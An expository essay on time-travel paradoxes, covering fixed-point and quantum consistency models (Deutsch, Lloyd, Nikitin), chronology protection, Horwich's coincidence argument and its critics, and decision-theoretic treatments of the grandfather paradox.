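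### Fixed points

The glancing blow is an example of a more general idea that John Wheeler and Richard Feynman put forward in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics* explains it with a camera. A photograph comes out of a time machine. We take a picture of it on black-and-white film, develop the negative, and send the negative back to be the photograph that came out. Although a negative reverses light and dark, there is no contradiction if the photograph is a uniform mid-grey, because its negative can be exactly the same grey.

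Let x be the shade, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that the film turns x into 1 − x. The loop is consistent if the shade that goes in equals the shade that came out:

x = 1 − x, so x = 1/2.

A fixed point is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. Every continuous rule f that takes the interval from 0 to 1 into itself has at least one fixed point. The difference f(x) − x cannot be negative at x = 0 or positive at x = 1, so, because f is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in the interval. The same holds for any finite number of such quantities taken together, and so for colour film.

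If x can only be 0 or 1, and the rule turns each into the other, there is no fixed point. Earman's rocket is an example, because it fires its probe only if none has arrived. A defender of Wheeler and Feynman's idea could reply that real switches move continuously from off to on, so the rocket might have a consistent history in which the switch sticks halfway.

But continuity does not always guarantee a consistent history. *Time Travel and Modern Physics* describes a pointer that can take any value between 0 and 1, but not 0 or 1. A machine reads the pointer that arrives from the future and sets the younger pointer to half that value. The only number equal to half of itself is 0, which is not allowed, so no consistent history exists. Some physical quantities do have ranges with a missing endpoint. An object with mass, for example, can get arbitrarily close to the speed of light but never reach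 it.

*The time travel paradox* constructs another case with no consistent history, in a flat universe that contains only pointlike massless particles. It then resolves the paradox within general relativity, which does not fix a unique future for a spacetime. Starting conditions that would lead to a contradiction in a universe with a time machine therefore need not lead to a time machine.

### Deutsch's model and Sider's reply

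In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch found a way to give even the strict yes/no reversal a fixed point. He applied the consistency condition to the quantum state of the looping system, rather than to a definite value such as 0 or 1. Consider a qubit, a quantum system that gives one of two results, 0 or 1, when someone measures it. It can be in a mixed state, with probability p of giving 0 and 1 − p of giving 1. Reversing the qubit swaps these probabilities, so the state that enters the machine matches the state that came out if

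p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2.

This is the same equation as for the photograph. The qubit gives only two results, but their probabilities vary continuously, so there is a fixed point, in which the looping system is in a 50:50 mixture of 0 and 1.

Violaris (2025), in *Entangling Disciplines*, states the general condition in terms of a traveller who meets her younger self:

ρ₁ = Tr₁[U(ρ₀ ⊗ ρ₁)U†].

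Here ρ₀ is the state of the younger self and ρ₁ is the state of the traveller who steps out of the machine. U represents their interaction, and Tr₁ discards whatever does not go back into the machine. The condition requires what goes into the machine to be in the same state as what came out. Deutsch proved that a solution always exists for systems with a finite number of distinguishable states.

It is less clear what the 50:50 state means for the grandfather. Deutsch favoured the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. On this view, the grandson kills his grandfather in one branch and was born in another, much as in the branching story Lewis considered.

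It is also doubtful how much of the solution depends on quantum mechanics. The mathematical physicists Tolksdorf and Verch have shown that classical statistical systems can satisfy Deutsch's consistency condition too, although Violaris argues that classical systems can do so only in special states. The yes/no loop becomes consistent because probabilities replace definite values, and we still need an account, such as many worlds, of what actually happens in a single case.

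Deutsch and the philosopher Michael Lockwood defended this approach in *Scientific American* in 1994 and argued that time travel makes sense only with many worlds. They set aside the free-will version of the grandfather paradox. People often think determinism already rules out free will, they wrote, so time travel adds no new threat. They thought the core of the paradox was an "autonomy principle", that we can arrange the matter around us in any way the laws of physics permit locally, whatever is going on elsewhere. In their example, Sonia met her older self as a young woman and now goes back determined to say something different from what she heard then. If there is only one history, something must stop her, and the autonomy principle is false.

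Sider (1997), in *A New Grandfather Paradox?*, replies first that the argument about Tim has little to do with determinism. People may still feel that Tim cannot kill his grandfather even if they think that we can be free in a deterministic world, or that the world is not deterministic. Sider then distinguishes two meanings of "can" in the autonomy principle. If it means only that the laws allow a world in which Sonia says the new words, the principle is true and harmless, because in that world she never said the old ones. If it means that her saying the new words must fit with everything else that actually happened, the principle is implausible, because the actual past often rules out things that the laws permit locally.

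Sider concludes that Deutsch and Lockwood must mean that what people can do depends only on their local circumstances. That is the same reason for thinking that Tim can kill his grandfather, who is within easy range of his rifle. So the supposedly new paradox is the same as the old one, and Lewis's account of "can" deals with both.

Sider is right that Sonia's case gives us no logical reason to accept many worlds, but he does not address the physicists' question. If Sonia were a machine as strict as Earman's rocket, Lewis's analysis would not give her a consistent history, but Deutsch's model would at least give her a consistent state.

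### Post-selection and simulated loops

Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different quantum model in 2011. It uses post-selection, which means running a process many times and keeping only the runs that end in a certain way. The model assigns probability zero to runs in which the state entering the machine would not match the state that came out, and scales up the probabilities of the remaining runs so that they add to 1.

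Suppose that a gun works 99 times out of 100 and a time traveller fires it at her younger self. Post-selection discards every run in which the gun works, because those runs contradict her history, so a misfire becomes certain even though its usual probability is 1 per cent. In Deutsch's model the gun works at its usual rate, and the traveller is in a 50:50 mixture of dead and alive. If the gun can never misfire, post-selection leaves no runs and gives no prediction, while Deutsch's model still gives the 50:50 mixture.

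In a 2011 experiment, Lloyd's group tested their model with single photons. Each photon carried two qubits, one in its polarization and one in its path, and an optical plate that rotated the polarization served as an adjustable "quantum gun". The group kept only the runs in which a final measurement gave the result that represents a completed loop, and reported that in those runs the photon never succeeded in "killing" its earlier self. Another group published a photon simulation of Deutsch's model in 2014. Both experiments simulated loops using photons that only moved forward in time, and Lloyd's group made the loop consistent by choosing which runs to keep.

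The small quantum-computer programs that Violaris wrote for teaching illustrate this. In one, the user chooses one of two quantum states that no single ordinary measurement can reliably tell apart. The program then sets a second qubit, which represents the time traveller, to the state that Deutsch's condition requires for that choice. This lets the circuit identify the user's state every time. Violaris points out that the program supplies the consistent state, whereas a real loop would have to produce it by itself. The exercise shows how powerful a computer with a Deutsch loop would be, but gives no evidence about whether the condition holds in nature.

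### Loops that stay consistent whatever anyone does

Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*, object that the models of Deutsch and Lloyd each avoid paradox by giving up either the rule of no new physics or people's freedom to do whatever they like in their own laboratories. They study loops that preserve both. Several closed laboratories each receive one message and send one message, and what each receives depends on what the others send, according to a fixed rule. The rule is acceptable only if there is exactly one consistent history whatever the people in the laboratories do.

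The requirement of exactly one history rules out more than the grandfather paradox. Suppose a single laboratory receives the opposite of the bit it sends. If the people inside send the bit they receive, there is no consistent history. If they send its opposite, there are two consistent histories, and nothing determines which one occurs. A single laboratory therefore cannot send any message to its own past. With two laboratories, the requirement implies that one must always come before the other.

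Three laboratories allow something new. Call the bits they send a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the bits they receive x₁, x₂ and x₃. One acceptable rule is:

- x₁ = a₃(1 − a₂)
- x₂ = a₁(1 − a₃)
- x₃ = a₂(1 − a₁)

Laboratory 1 receives a 1 only if laboratory 3 sends a 1 and laboratory 2 sends a 0, and the same rule applies to the others in turn round the circle. What each receives depends on both of the others, so none of them comes first. Yet no choice of actions leads to a contradiction. If they all pass on what they receive, for example, laboratory 1 can receive a 1 only if laboratory 3 receives one and laboratory 2 does not. But laboratory 3 can receive a 1 only if laboratory 2 receives one, so laboratory 1 receives a 0. By the same reasoning, the other two also receive a 0.

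*What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for such rules. It uses a list of every combination of messages that the laboratories could send, together with what each would receive. The rule is acceptable if and only if, for any two entries in the list, some laboratory receives the same message in both but sends different ones. A laboratory with a fixed way of responding always sends the same message when it receives the same message, so no two entries can both be consistent histories for the same set of choices. With three laboratories and one-bit messages, 744 rules pass the test, and in 64 of them no laboratory comes first.

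These results show that circular causation need not produce paradoxes, even with complete freedom of action. They do little to resolve the grandson's case, because he is in the position of the single laboratory. If he is free to do anything, nothing he does can affect what he receives from the past, but killing his grandfather would affect it. Physicists also do not know what physical system, if any, could produce all of these loops.

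### A particle that has to tunnel

Polchinski's ball can avoid a contradiction because it can strike itself at an angle. Nikitin (2026), in *Time-Travel Paradox in a Bohmian Extension of Deutsch's Approach*, rules this out by confining the collision to one dimension. A particle moves to the right and may meet its older self. It then enters a wormhole and returns to the past, whichever way it is going. If it continues to the right, it returns on the right, where it blocks its younger self. If it bounces back to the left, it returns on the left, out of the way.

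In classical physics this setup is a strict reversal. An older particle on the right makes the younger one bounce to the left, so it should have returned on the left. An older particle on the left lets the younger one through, so it should have returned on the right. Quantum mechanics adds the possibility of tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it does not have enough energy to cross. Let P be the probability that it does so when its older self is in the way, and let p be the probability that the older self is on the right. Deutsch's condition then gives

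p = (1 − p) + Pp, so p = 1/(2 − P).

As P shrinks towards zero, p approaches 1/2, the 50:50 state again.

To find out what a single particle does, Nikitin uses Bohmian mechanics, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every particle has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. He requires both the particle's quantum state and its actual position to match around the loop. In his model, in the history that satisfies both conditions, the particle meets its older self and tunnels through. The particle must tunnel however small P is, although in an ordinary collision with a very small P, tunnelling would almost never happen. If P is zero, no such history exists.

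The calculation depends on several approximations, and Nikitin assumes the routes through the wormhole rather than deriving them from a spacetime. Standard interpretations of quantum mechanics agree about the results of ordinary experiments, but in Nikitin's time loop a many-worlds theorist and a Bohmian would give different accounts of how the particle avoids the contradiction. The Bohmian account also requires an extremely unlikely event, just as post-selection requires the gun to misfire. Philosophers have long argued over whether such coincidences count against time travel.

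### Chronology protection

All of these proposals assume that time loops could exist. Hawking (1992) instead proposed the chronology protection conjecture, which holds that the laws of physics do not allow closed timelike curves to appear. Quantum fields have some energy even in empty space. Hawking argued that this energy would become very large wherever such a curve was about to form, and that its effect on spacetime would probably prevent the curve. Klinkhammer calculated that the energy grows in proportion to 1/t³, where t is the short time left before an observer reaches that place. He also found that the contributions of two kinds of field do not generally cancel out.

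The growth might stop at the tiny scales where physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity, which they did not have. Hawking thought this would not save the traveller, since the remaining disturbance would be enormous compared with the energies that hold molecules together.

If the conjecture is true, nobody will ever build Tim's time machine. But it concerns whether closed timelike curves can form, so it does not rule out a universe like Gödel's, where they have always existed.

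## Coincidence, explanation and rational choice since 1987

A traveller whose gun jams as he aims at his grandfather may have had bad luck. But if time machines were common, thousands of people might try to kill their grandfathers, and every one would have to fail. In *Asymmetries in Time* (1987), the philosopher Paul Horwich accepted that travel to the past is possible but argued that, for this reason, we should not expect it to happen.

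### Horwich's argument

The argument concerns travel to the recent past, where people could find their ancestors or their younger selves. Fernandes (2018), in *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, summarises it along these lines:

1. If people could travel to the recent past, many of them would attempt self-defeating acts, such as killing their own grandfathers.
2. Every attempt would fail, so there would be a long run of foiling events, such as jammed guns, slips and changes of heart.
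3. We have good reason to believe that such long runs of coincidences do not happen.
4. So we have good reason to believe that people will not travel to the recent past, or at least not often.

Ismael shows how large the coincidence could be. She imagines 70 of Earman's rockets, each programmed to fire a probe into the past unless the probe has already come back. Technicians start each rocket once a minute, 16 hours a day, for 17 years. That makes about 417 million runs, and something must go wrong in every one. Even if the rockets normally broke down half the time, the ordinary probability of 417 million breakdowns in a row would have more than 125 million zeros after the decimal point.

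She then adds a button to each rocket. Pressing it down disables the mechanism that would stop the launch, and the rocket nearly always works. With the button up, something always goes wrong. The technicians choose the position on a whim, and each breakdown has ordinary causes that have nothing to do with the button.

Smith replied to Horwich in 1997 by attacking the third step. We have never seen such runs of coincidences, which would normally be a good reason not to expect them, but it is a poor reason once someone has given us specific grounds to do so. Price (2026), in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*, quotes Smith's comparison. If a friend worries that the sun won't rise tomorrow, we can point out that it always has, but that doesn't answer an astronomer who has found a particular reason to think that the earth will stop turning tonight.

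We can state the point in terms of probability. Let T be the claim that people travel to the recent past and make many self-defeating attempts, and let C be the claim that a long run of foiling events occurs. T guarantees C, so

P(C) = P(T) + P(C | not T) × P(not T).

The tiny figure for the rockets is an estimate of P(C | not T), the probability of the run in a world without time travel. Horwich needs P(C) itself to be tiny, but P(C) can never be lower than P(T). Someone who gives T a one in ten chance must give C at least the same chance. Anyone who assumes that C is improbable is therefore already assuming that T is improbable.

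Ismael herself replies that, as with her failed phone calls, we have selected only failures. Suppose a historian collects a thousand attempted shootings from the 1920s in which the intended victim was still alive in 1950. All the snipers failed, one because his gun jammed, another because a horse bolted. We don't need a hidden force to explain why the victims survived, because the historian chose the cases by their outcome. Ismael thinks we do the same when we imagine a traveller aiming at his own grandfather, since only a man who survived long enough to have children can have a time-travelling grandson.

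The comparison shows why the mishaps need no common cause, but it is not perfect. The historian left out other shootings in which the victim died, whereas the rockets have no successful runs to leave out. The technicians could also announce in advance that the next million runs with the button up will fail. Price agrees with Ismael that this would not be anomalous in a world where people could build such rockets, but adds that it would still look very strange to us, because we have never seen anything like it.

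### Price's retraction

In his 1996 book *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point*, Price had supported Horwich, writing that the hypothesis of time travel can be made to imply things of arbitrarily low probability. He now accepts that this begged the question, and admits that he had exposed a similar mistake in cosmology in the same book. Some physicists had suggested that entropy, roughly the disorder of a physical system, will decrease if the universe eventually collapses. Critics replied that a decrease would be overwhelmingly improbable. But by the same statistics, entropy should have been higher in the distant past, when in fact it was extremely low. If something overrides the statistics in one direction of time, we cannot assume that nothing does so in the other.

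Price's new worry is that this kind of defence could protect almost any theory. Galileo argued against the Aristotelian view that heavier bodies fall faster by imagining a light stone tied to a heavy one. On that view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone because it weighs more. An Aristotelian could reply in Lewis's style that the pair cannot fall both slower and faster, so some ordinary mishap will spoil the experiment whenever anyone tries it. This reply is consistent, and we would beg the question if we called the mishaps improbable. But we have good reason to prefer Galileo's theory, which is simpler and doesn't need the mishaps.

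Price therefore assesses time travel by the standards that Lewis used for other theories. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis argued that we should believe in a vast number of other possible worlds because the gain in unity and economy outweighs the theory's drawbacks. He took the theory's fruitfulness as a reason to think it true. Price knows of no strong argument for including time travel in our account of the actual world, and he thinks it has serious drawbacks, including the strange behaviour of Ismael's rockets. Causal loops would also allow faster-than-light signals, which many physicists are reluctant to accept because ruling them out helps reconcile quantum mechanics with relativity.

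By Lewis's standards, then, the disadvantages of accepting time travel so outweigh the benefits that we seem to have a reason to think it does not happen. Price does not defend this last step himself, but leaves it as a challenge to anyone who thinks Lewis's paper establishes much more than consistency. Lewis's main conclusion survives, since he claimed only that time travel is possible, and Price is asking what to believe about our own world. The balance of benefits and disadvantages could also change if physicists found that their best theory required closed timelike curves.

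### Does Tim's failure need an explanation?

Tim's failures may still seem mysterious even if they are not improbable. In *The End of Mystery*, Baron and Colyvan (2019) think the mystery comes from confusing three questions: why Tim failed on a particular afternoon, why all his attempts failed, and why he was bound to fail whatever he tried. A jammed gun explains why he failed that afternoon, but not why he was bound to fail, because the gun could easily have worked.

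Baron and Colyvan compare Tim with Bridget, who is trying to cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. One day she fails because she gets distracted and crosses the same bridge twice. But she could never have succeeded, as Leonhard Euler proved in 1735. A walker who passes through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so only the places where she starts and finishes can have an odd number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number. Baron and Colyvan argue that logic explains Tim's failures just as mathematics explains Bridget's, since his success would be a contradiction. They think Lewis would have disliked this answer because he held that all explanation is causal.

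Smith thinks there is nothing here to explain. If someone asks why he left his shoes on the floor instead of putting them in the cupboard, he can answer that he was tired. But he should reject the question of why he didn't put them both in the cupboard and not in the cupboard, because it describes nothing he could have done. He gives the same response when asked what stops a time traveller from crushing a leaf that nobody crushed. In his view, defenders of time travel who answer that a gust of wind moved the leaf are treating a confused question as a sensible one.

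This is a good reply to the question as Smith words it. But we can also ask why the traveller didn't crush that leaf, without stating in the question that nobody did. Crushing a leaf is possible, so the gust of wind is a good answer. Smith gives a reason not to look for a general force that protects the past, but each failure can still have an ordinary cause, as Lewis thought.

Loewenstein argues that Tim's case differs from Bridget's because Tim needs a foiling event. Bridget could walk for ever without getting tired or making a mistake and still never complete her route. Similarly, nothing has to stop a painter from making a chair both red and green all over, because painting it red already makes it not green. But if Tim keeps shooting at Grandfather, something has to go wrong every time. Usually, logic only rules out two incompatible outcomes occurring together, and causes determine which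 one occurs. In Tim's case, logic seems to require one particular outcome, Grandfather's survival. Loewenstein finds it mysterious that logic could ensure that a banana peel is in the right place to make Tim slip.

Loewenstein is right that Tim needs a mishap and Bridget does not. The mystery, however, also depends on a step from the claim that nobody can succeed in a self-defeating act to the claim that Tim's failure was never contingent, meaning that it could not have gone otherwise. Ismael denies that this follows. There are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

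- Necessarily, if an attempt is self-defeating, it fails.
- If an attempt is self-defeating, it fails necessarily.

Only the upper claim is a truth of logic, and the lower one does not follow from it. It is necessary that all bachelors are unmarried, but a particular bachelor could have married. In the same way, the man Tim aims at could have died in 1921.

Logic by itself doesn't require Grandfather to survive either. It rules out only a history in which Tim owes his existence to Grandfather's survival and also prevents that survival. It allows histories in which Grandfather dies young and Tim never exists, or in which Grandfather lives and Tim stays at home. Grandfather has to survive only because we stipulated that his grandson is there with a rifle, which is Ismael's point about selection.

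Loewenstein replies that if Tim had never existed, he would not have made the attempt, so such histories do not show that the attempt could have succeeded. Her earlier *Against the Standard Solution to the Grandfather Paradox* (2022) develops this reply with the case of Timna, who tries to kill her infant self. Suppose everyone necessarily develops from the fertilised egg they in fact came from. The woman and the baby are then the same person in every possible world that contains them both. If the baby had died, the woman could have been there only in some bizarre way, such as by appearing out of nothing. Loewenstein argues that we should set such worlds aside, which makes it much more plausible that Timna's failure was never contingent. But the argument now depends on a theory of personal identity and on which possible worlds matter, as well as on logic.

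Loewenstein sees no puzzle if Tim's friend John goes back to kill Tim's grandfather. John will fail too, but he could have succeeded, in which case Tim would never have been born. Yet if a thousand friends like John each tried to kill someone else's future grandfather, they would all fail through the same kinds of mishap. If those failures need no special enforcement, it is hard to see why Tim's should.

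### Deliberating when sure of failure

Horwich assumed that travellers would keep making self-defeating attempts. Smith had also replied in 1997 that people are unlikely to keep trying to do what they are certain will not happen, so it is no objection to time travel that such behaviour would lead to unlikely events. Fernandes offers a more principled reason to expect few attempts. She argues that we cannot reasonably deliberate about whether to do something if we are already certain that we will or won't do it, unless that certainty comes from our own decision. Part of the purpose of deliberating is to settle what we will do, so there is no point in it if we already know. She means everyday certainty, like the kind we have when we leave a bag in a room over lunch and take for granted that the room will still be there.

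In ordinary life we have records of the past but not of the future, so we are rarely this certain about our future actions. Tim remembers Grandfather as an old man, and he could have brought photographs and newspaper cuttings with him. Fernandes concludes that Tim cannot reasonably deliberate about killing Grandfather. He cannot reasonably deliberate about killing the business partner either if he knows that the partner survived, even though his own existence does not depend on the partner's survival. He may still be able to deliberate about trying, if trying only means doing things like pulling the trigger.

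Fernandes applies the same condition to a traveller who is certain of success. Tam goes back to kill her grandfather, finds a sickly youth who is not expected to survive the next winter, and decides to save him with medicine. Fernandes thinks her deliberation is also unreasonable, because she already knows that he will live. This is harder to accept, because Tam does not know that he would live without the medicine, and her buying it may be what saves him. So she still has a reason to think about whether to buy it.

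If travellers learn to act rationally, they will stop attempting what they know will fail, and there will be no long runs of coincidences. Fernandes admits that Tim could avoid her condition by taking a pill that makes him forget what he knows. Her argument also does not apply to rockets, which do not deliberate. She points out that in such cases adding a causal loop changes how a system is likely to behave, so our usual expectations are unreliable.

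### Is the rifle worth buying?

Even if Tim cannot reasonably deliberate about killing Grandfather, he can ask whether it is worth buying a rifle to try.

*Illustration.* The rifle costs 10, killing Grandfather would be worth 100 to Tim, and a marksman in his position ordinarily has a 95% chance of a fatal hit. If Tim does not buy the rifle, he gains and loses nothing. Using the ordinary chance, the expected value of buying it and shooting is

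0.95 × 100 − 10 = +85.

But Tim remembers Grandfather alive many years later. If he is certain that this memory is accurate, his probability of success is 0, and the expected value is

0 × 100 − 10 = −10.

If he instead thinks there is a probability q that he is wrong about Grandfather's survival, and that he would then have the ordinary chance of a hit, the expected value of buying the rifle is 95q − 10. On this calculation, he should buy it only if q is more than about 10.5%.

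Lewis's work on chance supports using the evidence. In 1980 he proposed the Principal Principle, that our confidence in an outcome should normally match what we believe its objective chance to be. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) explains that Lewis made an exception for "inadmissible" evidence, which gives direct information about how a chance process turns out. A reliable crystal ball would provide such evidence, and Lewis thought it should override the known chance. Tim's memory gives him the same kind of information, so he should expect to fail however good his aim is.

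It may not follow that Lewis would advise Tim to save his money. Lewis defended causal decision theory, which values an act by what the agent believes it would bring about. Its rival, evidential decision theory, values an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. Both multiply the value of each possible outcome by a probability and add up the results. The evidential theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, while the causal theory uses a probability that reflects the agent's beliefs about what the act can influence.

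Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or the box and an extra $1,000. A predictor who is right about 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the box if he predicted that you would leave the $1,000, and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. Evidential theorists take only the box, because the evidential expected value of doing so is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both. Causal theorists, including Lewis, take both, because your choice cannot affect what is already in the box, and whatever it contains, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both.

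For Tim's rifle, evidential decision theory gives −10. The result under causal decision theory depends on the earlier dispute over ability. If Tim's shot has the same power to kill as Tom's, as Lewis's comparison of the two snipers suggests, the result is +85. If Vihvelin is right that Tim would fail however he tried, shooting would not cause Grandfather's death, and the result is −10. Fernandes's approach also gives −10, because in assessing what would happen if Tim shot, she holds fixed whatever his evidence settles independently of his decision, including Grandfather's survival.

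Price argues that Lewis's views conflict in a certain class of decisions, because letting inadmissible evidence override the chances amounts to following evidential decision theory. Tim's choice seems to be one of these decisions. Spending the money is also harder to defend than taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. There, Lewis could say that people who take one box are richer only because the predictor rewarded them in advance. Tim cannot explain his loss that way, since he pays 10 for an attempt he is sure will fail.

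Price's remedy extends a proposal about chance that he credits to Ned Hall. If a crystal ball reliably shows how a chance process will turn out, Hall would say that the chance itself is unusual, not that we should ignore it. Price suggests treating causation similarly, so that what counts as a cause depends partly on what a rational agent could use as a means to an end. In Tim's case, the chance of a fatal hit would never really have been 95%, and shooting would not be a means of killing Grandfather. Both decision theories would then give −10.

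Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, defend this approach with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man discovers that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. Price and Liu suppose that saying it costs him twopence. If saying "Click!" now prevents anyone from having sent a bill the day before, causal and evidential decision theory agree that he should pay the twopence.

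We therefore cannot apply causal decision theory until we know what causes what. Its defenders cannot settle this by asking what it would be rational to do, because their theory uses causation to work out what is rational. If they settle it another way, such as by requiring causes to come before their effects, they have to explain why causation in that sense should guide our choices. Lewis could not impose that requirement, because he accepted backward causation. He would have had to rely on his theory of counterfactuals, which Wasserman and Dowe argue gives the wrong results for some time travellers.
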